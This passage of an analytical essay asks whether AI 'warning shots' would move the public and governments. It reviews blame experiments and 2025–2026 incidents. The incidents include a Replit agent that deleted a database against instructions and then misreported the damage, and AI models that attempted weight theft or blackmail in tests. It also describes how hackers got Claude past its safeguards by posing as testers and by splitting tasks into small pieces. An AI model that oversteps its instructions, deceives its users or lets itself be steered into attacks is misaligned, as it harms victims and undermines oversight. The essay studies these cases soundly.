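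The commenter, who admitted to still learning how officials think, saw a drawback in relying on officials' fears. Alarms about misuse might bring attention, money and a willingness to intervene in the AI race, but they would make it harder to argue for measures aimed specifically at misalignment. An official who has just seen criminals hack a power grid will want to keep AI away from criminals, but that would not prevent a model from misbehaving for an honest user.

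Another participant replied that a fuller demonstration would be much more compelling. A developer that caught a model trying to escape could let the attempt continue in a fake environment and record what it did next. If the model tried to make and release bioweapons, officials would not need any theory to be frightened. The participant conceded that parts of the fake environment would be hard to build. Skeptics could also call the demonstration contrived. They could say the same of an experiment Anthropic published in late 2024, in which its Claude model sometimes tried to steal its own weights when an artificial setup gave it an easy opportunity. Someone returned to the LessWrong discussion to complain that nobody seemed to care.

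A third participant pointed out that US officials also respond to signs that their own analysts have told them to expect. If an intelligence briefing six months earlier had listed a model copying itself as a sign of danger, the event would seem much less odd when it happened. On this view, the difference in how officials respond to misuse and misalignment depends partly on what they have read, which advocates can change.

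The LessWrong question also cited a study in which people skeptical of AI risk estimated how new evidence would affect them. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said this would rise to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. One suggested explanation for the smaller increase was that they expected the public to react strongly to a disaster, which would reduce the remaining risk. If so, they were avoiding sleepwalk bias. Their answers concern beliefs about catastrophe, though, and someone can support strict rules without thinking that extinction is likely.

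### Preparing the public

Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, took the argument about preparation further in a later essay. Elmore objected to hoping for disasters at all and argued that an unprepared public would not understand one.

Elmore imagined a misaligned AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive care patients because it calculates that this will minimize costs and suffering. News would come from one hospital at a time. One would report a power outage and another a faulty software update, while a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people wouldn't believe it. In this story, the response fails before anyone has to decide whom to blame, because people don't find out in time that AI was involved.

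According to Elmore, an event works as a warning shot when people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognize it quickly, and can see what to do next. Elmore's own example is ChatGPT, which was much better at conversation than Elmore had thought computers could be. Elmore had already spent years thinking about what such a machine would mean, and responded by changing careers and starting PauseAI US. This is one person's reaction to an impressive product, so it is weak evidence about how the public would react to deaths.

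Elmore was writing about AI dangers in general, but misuse incidents meet her conditions more easily than misalignment incidents do. People already know what a robbery or a terrorist attack is and what the police should do about it. They would have to learn what a misalignment incident is and what should be done about it.

### Doubts about governments

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) doubted that governments would respond well even to an enormous warning. In early 2021, Soares had urged people in the effective altruism movement to push for better biosecurity after COVID-19, as a practice run for AI. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This ban should have been far easier to win than limits on AI, because few researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work, whereas AI has huge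 commercial interests behind it. By October 2022, in Soares's judgment, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

In the LessWrong discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a government can be bad at one problem and good at a harder one, and that COVID was a single example. Another reader listed cases in which governments had acted forcefully, including the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug. COVID and the September 11 attacks fit the asymmetry, because the attacks had an obvious culprit while scientists still dispute whether COVID came from a laboratory, which leaves it with no agreed culprit. Y2K fits badly, because governments and companies spent heavily to fix a software fault that nobody had intended.

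Hubinger and Rohin Shah said they had mainly hoped that warning shots would influence AI companies and researchers, not governments. The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to put a number on the whole idea by multiplying four rough guesses:

- a 75% chance that at least one warning shot occurs
- a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for it
- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to carry out the plan
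- a 5% chance that the plan then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen

The result is about 0.66%, which Lifland considered fairly high for a single way of reducing AI risk. The estimate is low mainly because of the last guess, which has little to do with how politicians react.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagined a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger had always been AI in "the wrong hands" and that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. This reaction to misuse would increase the risk from misalignment. But Yudkowsky and Soares also noted that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which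 had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Officials who already wanted to stop the race to superintelligence could use a misuse disaster in the same way.

### Which claims could later events test?

Gwern's point about definitions is not a prediction, but most of the other arguments imply something that observers could check.

| Claim | What would count against it |
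|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: signs of AGI will always be arguable | Experts broadly agree on a sign before AGI arrives |
| Gwern: people get used to small failures | Public concern grows as similar failures recur |
| LessWrong comment: officials care more about AI attacks than about a model that tries to escape | Officials react just as strongly to an escape attempt that the company stopped |
| Elmore: an unprepared public will be confused | People who knew little about the danger quickly demand relevant measures |
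| Soares: governments will not respond adequately | A warning shot leads to effective international limits on AI |

Elmore's claim is hard to refute because she could attribute any successful warning shot to earlier campaigning. To test it, researchers would need to have measured public understanding before the event. Soares's standard is so demanding that a government could pass major AI laws without meeting it.

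The LessWrong comment offers the best test of the asymmetry because it names an audience and predicts which events that audience will react to. It doesn't cover the case of a model that breaks into another organization's computers without anyone asking it to. If officials care mainly about whether an event looks like an attack, they should react strongly even after learning that no person ordered it, but if they need a person to blame, they should then lose interest.

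## Experiments on how people blame AI systems, users and developers

Much of the disagreement about warning shots is about whether people get angry only when a human is to blame, or also when a machine or a company is. Researchers have tested this with short fictional stories that keep the harm the same but vary who or what caused it.

### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which they called the algorithmic outrage deficit. Their eight studies were about hiring and used a scenario based on a program that Amazon built and then scrapped because it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

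In the usual version, many women apply to an invented software company called AeonTech, but it hires almost none of them. The cause is the first round of screening, in which applicants get one to five stars and women get fewer than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the rating, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

In the main test, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. They averaged 73 when a person had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. The result calls for some caution because the researchers enlarged the sample after the first 240 participants gave an unclear result. But five replications, which also covered discrimination by race and age, all found a gap. The gap was smallest (0.26) in the largest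 replication, with about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, so the true effect is probably modest.

Bigman and colleagues explained the gap in outrage by the motives people perceived. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for all of the difference in outrage. In another study, participants rated the algorithm as twice as objective as the specialist, although both had treated women the same way. Bigman and colleagues raised the possibility that people who see prejudice in an algorithm are attributing it to whoever built or trained it.

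Using an algorithm reduced anger at the discrimination itself much more than it reduced anger at the company. Before participants knew about any discrimination, they were already more outraged at AeonTech for screening applicants with an algorithm (24) than with a specialist (11). Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist, to totals of about 65 and 60, which were too close to count as a real difference. When other participants compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the discriminating algorithm less harshly, but only by about 5 points. In the last study, participants were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

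Bigman and colleagues also surveyed 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies. These workers too were slightly less outraged by the algorithm (6.2 on a seven-point scale) than by a person (6.6), but they were about equally keen for the company to apologize, audit itself and try to hire more women. Although a sample this size could miss a small difference, the result suggests that people can be less angry and still want the company to do as much.

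The deficit gives some support to the attributability asymmetry, but it is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the human in these stories is a biased employee rather than someone who misuses an AI system. Second, discrimination depends on motive more than most harms do, because an employer can have many legitimate reasons for preferring one applicant. By contrast, customers whose money is stolen from a bank account have lost it whatever the thief's motive.

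### The same robbery as misuse and as misalignment

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado directly compared misuse with misalignment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Investigators trace the hack to a conversation with a user named Henry Brown.

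British and American participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. A participant could therefore blame every party heavily or blame none.

In the first study, 50 people read a misalignment version, in which Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided on its own to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee them (68 against 38). About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intent or foresight, and a fifth mentioned the AI's autonomy.

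The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third swapped the roles of Brown and the AI. The average blame ratings were:

| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his ambitions, and the AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
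| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 57 for the AI's order, 87 for Brown's hacking | See left |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When the AI gave the order and Brown carried it out, in other words, participants blamed Brown at 87 and the AI at 57.

Participants blamed Brown most when he ordered the crime, although the AI did the hacking. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 52 when Brown had ordered the crime and 69 when the AI had chosen it itself. Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy, because an AI that follows orders seems compelled, which reduces blame in Alicke's model. The wording may also have contributed, since the story called Brown "a malicious user" only when he ordered the hack.

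The two versions in which the AI chose the crime got almost identical blame scores, although a safety researcher would find one much more worrying than the other. In one, the AI found a criminal way to carry out a vague request. In the other, Brown made no request but told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign, and it began seeking power for itself. Participants blamed the AI no more in this version, and they still gave Brown a blame score of 49 for little more than talking about his plans. If the public reacts to real incidents in the same way, evidence that a system was seeking power may add little to the blame.

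The most-blamed party received a blame score of 87 in the misuse version and about 74 in the misalignment versions, so people do blame someone or something for misalignment. A political response is difficult because most of this blame goes to a program, which nobody can arrest, and the human involved did not ask for a crime.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

When the roles were swapped, participants blamed Brown, the human, more than the AI for the same act. Brown's blame rating for choosing to hack the bank was 94, compared with 74 for the AI. The ratings for ordering the hack were 87 for Brown and 57 for the AI. The gap was widest for carrying out someone else's order, at 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI.

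These comparisons are between separate groups, and the people who read the swapped stories were about seven years older on average. Some of them may also not have taken the stories seriously, because an AI telling a man to make money is a strange premise. The gaps of 20 to 40 points are probably too large for these factors to explain completely.

Earlier studies differed on whether people blame machines less than humans. Carro and Lagnado note that some studies of self-driving cars found that people blamed the system more than the human, while a study set in agriculture found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision. The bank robbery is only one setting, and all the participants lived in two rich countries.

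### Adding a negligent developer

Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about the AI's developer, the obvious candidate for blame in a misalignment incident, until their fourth study. In the misuse version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer had not tested the AI's security properly, and Brown had left it running while he went grocery shopping.

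| Average blame | Brown | The AI | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Misalignment | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the misalignment version, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, and nearly as much as other participants blamed Brown for ordering a robbery. This is the best experimental evidence against the attributability asymmetry, and it fits the objection that misalignment has a culprit, the company that built the system. These participants readily held a human party responsible, although some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does.

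In the misalignment version, the developer seems to have drawn blame away from Brown but not from the AI. Brown's rating fell from 50 in the earlier study to 36, even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised, and the AI's rating did not change significantly. In the misuse version, Brown's rating did not change, and participants still gave the developer a blame rating of 78. The presence of a criminal therefore doesn't necessarily stop people from blaming a careless company, which counts against the prediction that a hostile state would absorb the backlash after an AI-assisted attack.

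However, both versions describe a developer that did something wrong, and both begin with "Investigations confirmed". After a real incident, outsiders may not know for months whether the developer did anything wrong. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, so we don't know how much people would blame a company simply for having built a system that went wrong.

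The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. In the misalignment version, participants rated blame at 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and only 28 for Brown. Brown had done nothing different, but he seemed to matter less when the story included more AI components. Part of the drop may have come from leaving out his political campaign in this version, but the first study had also left it out, and his blame rating there was 45. In the misuse version, splitting the AI made little difference, and participants rated Brown's blame at 93. A technical report on a real misalignment incident would normally describe the system part by part, which might take attention away from the user in the same way.

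### What jurors do with the AI's share of fault

People who rate blame on separate scales don't have to choose between the AI and the company, but jurors do, because their percentages of fault must add up to 100 and an AI system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases about unintentional harm. Each person judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

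The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Only 36% assigned the AI any fault in either of their cases. That looks low compared with the ratings in the bank robbery scenario, but the tasks were very different. Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors legal tests for fault, and any fault the jurors assigned to the AI reduced the share left for the other parties. The cases also included careless victims and users.

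The jurors then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and they had to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors who had given identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript went in different directions:

| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
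| Juror who increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | None |
| Juror who reduced the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | None |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when any of the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user. This happened in 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. The count includes jurors who increased everyone else's share in proportion, like the one who ended with 12%, 47% and 41%. In 27% of verdicts, the victim or user got more than a proportional share. Shifting blame to victims can reduce their compensation, because courts usually award less to victims who were partly at fault.

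Whether leakage is a problem depends on whether the company should answer for its AI. One juror thought it should, writing that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". Another gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". That juror treated the AI as a culprit and the company as only indirectly connected to the harm. People could blame an AI heavily and still excuse its maker in this way, although the bank-robbery ratings suggest that they don't usually do so when they know the maker was negligent.

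Money made little difference to these judgments. Nguyen and colleagues told some jurors about liability rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change what a victim receives, and showed them the payouts as they entered their fault percentages. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 verdicts (4%) crossed a threshold that affected compensation, compared with 3 of 131 (2%) among jurors who had not heard about the rules. One juror made what they called "a small adjustment" to the victim's fault, from 50% to 49%, which was just enough to preserve the compensation.

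### How people describe AI misbehavior

In experiments, researchers tell participants what happened and ask them to rate it, so the results can't show how people would interpret an incident on their own. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. Few mentioned bad behavior when they talked about chatbots in general, but nearly all could give examples, such as false information and bias, when asked directly. Banks then showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly.

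In one scenario, a military user asked an AI for advice, and it sent its analysis to the user's superiors instead, calling the commander's approval "inconsequential". Twenty of the 28 participants thought this was bad, and one called it "pretty much rebellion". But they also complained that the AI had not delivered what the user asked for, which is how people talk about a faulty product. When a chatbot told someone to write a paper without any logic, several suspected that it was broken or that someone had hacked it.

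Banks heard two complaints about most of the conversations, that the AI had not done its job and that it had been rude or aggressive. Krueger had said that people hear warnings about AI as either science fiction or boring software problems. The interviews suggest that people can see the same event both ways, so which view they favor may depend on how officials and reporters describe it.

The interviewees often blamed humans. Seventeen brought up harmful human uses of AI, and one said of such cases, "That's a people problem." Interviewees also blamed programmers for making the chatbot misbehave, and users for writing poor prompts or for arguing with it when they could have walked away. In another conversation, a chatbot revealed that it had been using a person's chats to increase profits. Only six interviewees thought this was simply bad, and some said the user should have known better.

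The group was small and included few conservatives, and Banks interpreted the interviews alone. The conversations involved nothing as serious as a bank robbery. Still, the tendency to blame the user resembles what happened to the victim and user in the mock trials, and it is a reason to doubt that developers will get all the blame for misalignment.

### Does humanizing language change whom people blame?

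In the mock trials, jurors who thought that AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to assign fault to one. The correlations were about 0.1 and may just be chance. The trials therefore gave little sign that journalists unintentionally shift blame from companies to AI systems when they write, as they often do, that an AI "thinks", "wants" or "decides".

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They wrote two versions of each of several real articles about language models and recommendation systems, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, 718 Americans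 ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms.

Humanizing language had little or no effect on any of these rankings. In both versions, people ranked the user first on average, then the developer and then the AI. When Hou and colleagues analyzed only the articles on language models, the evidence on users and AI systems was inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible. Years of reading such language might also have a larger effect than a single session.

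The harms in this study mostly involved people who relied on false information from an AI, such as a restaurant whose chatbot got a customer's allergy question wrong. People naturally hold someone responsible for not checking. None of the stories involved an AI that broke into a bank by itself, so the rankings may not apply to the trader's agent.

How people think about an AI could still affect whom they blame, even if a few words can't change how they think about it. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. An agent that plans a burglary for hours may give people a much stronger impression of a mind than an article that says an AI "thinks".

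Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including coverage of an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive. These readers became noticeably more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Yet when ranking who was to blame, they placed users and developers about where they had before, and any change in how they ranked the AI was too small to be clear.

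### Blame, outrage and support for regulation

These studies measured several different reactions, and only two of them allow a direct comparison of misuse with misalignment.

| Reaction | Closest evidence | Compares misuse with misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: who brought the harm about | Bank robbery | Yes |
| Blame: who deserves criticism for it | Bank robbery | Yes |
| Outrage: how angry people are | Hiring discrimination | No, it compares a person with an algorithm |
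| Liability: who should answer for it legally | Hiring discrimination and mock trials | No |
| Support for regulation | None | No |

People blamed the AI heavily in the bank robbery study but were less outraged at the algorithm in the hiring studies. These results are compatible if blame depends more on who chose the act and outrage depends more on why. An AI that decides to rob a bank has made the choice, but people may not see greed or malice in it. Carro and Lagnado also found that people blamed an AI less than a human who did the same thing, which is consistent with the outrage deficit.

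The results about companies differ for a simpler reason, I suspect, than the kind of harm involved.

The hiring stories gave no information about whether AeonTech had tested its algorithm or ignored a warning, while the bank-robbery stories clearly showed that the developer was negligent. As with older accidents, people may blame a company less until they learn it was careless. Researchers could check this by telling the same story with a careful developer, a negligent one and one whose conduct is unknown.

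According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier research by Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. People may want a company to compensate victims without being especially angry at it.

None of the studies measured whether an incident made people want stricter laws on AI. The closest evidence comes from the Norwegian workers, whose support for an apology, an audit and fairer hiring did not clearly depend on whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated. Bigman and colleagues cite research showing that outrage can lead people to punish wrongdoers and act together, and they worry that the outrage deficit could weaken collective action against discrimination. Incidents without a human culprit could plausibly draw a weaker political response for this reason. But people can also support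 regulation out of fear, and the readers who grew more worried about AI did not change their minds about who was responsible.

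## AI crimes and AI malfunctions from 2025 to June 2026

From mid-2025, people could compare real cases of misuse and malfunction instead of hypothetical ones. Hackers used AI agents to break into companies and governments, and people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. In the same period, a coding agent deleted a customer's database against instructions, and Grok praised Hitler although its developer had not intended it to. Governments responded to some of these incidents within days and to others hardly at all, and whether a person had ordered the harm explains only part of the difference.

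### Hackers who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders who were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and confirms that the intruders got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002.

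The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defenses. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

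Although Claude did most of the hacking, lawmakers in Washington blamed China. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified authorities and published a report on the operation on November 13, 2025. On November 26, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked the company to testify. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) called the hacking a "partially autonomous PRC cyber operation". Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director on December 2, and the House hearing took place on December 17. Participants in the bank-robbery experiment had likewise blamed the man who ordered the hack more than the AI.

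China rejected the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers also disputed Anthropic's account because it didn't include technical traces that others could check. The lawmakers relied on the account despite these objections.

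Having a culprit brought the incident political attention but very little coercive action. Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked in their letter which agencies had investigated and when Anthropic had first told them, so even senators apparently didn't know who was in charge. In the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Chairman Andy Ogles said, "This is not about slowing innovation." Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat, criticized President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. He also wanted to extend a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The committee promoted two cybersecurity bills when it announced the hearing, but both had cleared committee before Anthropic's disclosure. Neither the letter, the hearing, nor the bills restricted Anthropic or the use of Claude.

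The remedy officials and companies mentioned most often was more AI. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said in a television interview that if "the bad guys" were going to attack with AI, the United States should defend itself with AI. Royal Hansen of Google told the hearing that defenders needed the same automation as the attackers, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025). Anthropic said it kept releasing models that people could misuse on this scale because the same abilities were crucial for defense. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI companies would respond to an AI-made bioweapon with much the same argument.

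A larger theft drew a weaker official reaction. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the intruder's conversations with Claude in publicly available data. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…* reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

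The intruder claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because honest testers have no reason to hide what they do. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. According to Gambit, this took 40 minutes, and Claude then generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity.

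Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts, but nobody publicly identified the culprit. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved. Researchers disagreed about whether the hacker was one person or a small group. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, though perhaps not these. After Gambit published its findings, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked the February activity to more activity in June 2026, which suggests that nobody had stopped the intruder.

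The Mexican breach is a problem for the attributability asymmetry because it was an obviously intentional crime on an enormous scale, yet it drew a weak political response. The attacker's anonymity can't be the whole explanation, since the unidentified Tylenol poisoner still prompted new rules. In Mexico, the victims included the institutions that would have had to respond, and confirming the breach would have meant admitting that their own security had failed. Parts of the government denied that the breach happened, which made it hard for the government to lead a crackdown.

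### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. The pictures showed women and children without their consent. Swedish political leaders protested after a user had Grok make such an image of the deputy prime minister.

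The users deliberately asked for harmful images, so this was misuse. But xAI had built a tool that generated them and published them on the company's own network. Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that X also emphasized its users' conduct, saying that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts.

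Governments mostly went after the company:

- **January 2:** India's IT ministry directed X to take the images down and to report within 72 hours on what it was doing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026).
- **By January 12:** Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reported.
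- **January 12:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X.
- **January 14:** California's governor and attorney general demanded answers from xAI, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*.

X restricted Grok's image tool on January 14, less than two weeks after India's notice. Ofcom had not fined X, but Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explains that the regulator could fine the company up to 10% of its global revenue and seek to block the service in Britain. The US federal government had done little by then, although the United States was one of X's two largest markets.

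Britain planned measures against both users and companies. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the government said it would urgently bring into force an offense of creating intimate images without consent, which would apply to users. It would also ban apps made to produce such images, and it was looking for a way to regulate chatbots that existing law did not cover. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* quotes Prime Minister Keir Starmer blaming the company: "if X cannot control Grok, we will".

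These governments had thousands of individual wrongdoers to pursue but found it more useful to pressure one company, which could switch the feature off for everyone.

### Two malfunctions in July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Earlier in the project, it had filled a database with records of about 4,000 invented people.

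Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Within days, the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and it offered Lemkin a refund. No government agency appears to have taken action. Agencies seem to have had little reason to, since the incident affected one customer, who was publicly experimenting with the product and recovered his data.

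On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions to put less weight on avoiding offense, and some users had provoked it with their prompts. In Stone's terms, the posts look more like an inadvertent harm than an accident, because xAI didn't want Grok to praise Hitler but had deliberately moved its behavior slightly in that direction.

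Officials in some countries reacted faster than they later did to the sexualized images. On July 9, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan and others, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report xAI to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians. In the United States, three members of Congress wrote to Musk to complain about the antisemitic posts. Less than a week after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

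Turkey could act within a day because it already had laws against insulting the president and courts that routinely blocked online content. The judges didn't have to establish whether anyone at xAI had meant to insult him. Turkey and Poland acted mainly over insults to their own politicians, so their speed is weak evidence of how governments respond to AI malfunctions in general.

### Bugs, glitches and human motives

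xAI and Replit both treated their incidents as engineering problems, though neither company's main statement used the word "bug" or "glitch". On July 12, 2025, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and traced it to "an update to a code path" that had been active for 16 hours. According to xAI, outdated code had made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, described which database the company's agent had deleted and which new safeguards would prevent a repeat.

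People outside Replit more often described the agent in human terms. Lemkin wrote that Replit's product had gone "rogue" and accused it of lying. News stories repeated the agent's line "I panicked instead of thinking", which made a better headline than the missing barrier between two databases. An AI model can write a convincing confession like this without having felt panic.

Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He attributed a human motive to the chatbot while also describing a fault that engineers could fix, and he shifted some of the blame to the users who had manipulated it. Gawkowski objected to treating the chatbot as a person: "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence."

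Comments on these two cases include both of the misreadings Krueger described, the rogue machine and the boring software fault, sometimes about the same incident. Two cases are too few to show which misreading is more common. In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), an interview about a proposed warning system for policymakers, the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that people often dismiss worrying behavior in commercial systems as "glitches". Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a gradual process in which a model withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions.

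Replit's agent showed two of these signs when it acted against an instruction and then gave its user false information about the damage. It is unclear whether the agent meant to mislead him. Replit could restore the lost data from a backup and change its product, but that would not show whether other agents would behave the same way with more at stake.

Describing AI in human terms was just as common in the misuse cases. Anthropic wrote that the spies had "convinced" Claude, and compared their methods to social engineering, which normally means tricking people into giving access to a computer system. It described the passwords Claude made up as "hallucination", the industry's usual word for false output. But Anthropic also named a Chinese group, so lawmakers had little reason to discuss Claude's supposed motives.

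### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which became the main US federal response to AI-enabled hacking in this period. A new model's ability to find security flaws prompted the order more than any particular crime did. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that it considered its Mythos model too good at finding software weaknesses to release publicly. By June, according to the company, Mythos had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source programs.

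Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos sped up the White House's existing work on AI policy. Officials considered requiring government approval for new models. Under an earlier draft of the order, companies would have been asked to submit models 90 days in advance. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised his objections directly with Trump, and Trump canceled a signing ceremony in late May. The final order cut the period to at most 30 days and made participation voluntary.

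The order has three main parts:

- **Defense (section 2):** Agencies must strengthen their own computer systems, help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.
- **Testing (section 3):** The National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to them. The section explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory license.
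- **Prosecution (section 4):** The Attorney General must prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer illegally, or to further another crime while doing so.

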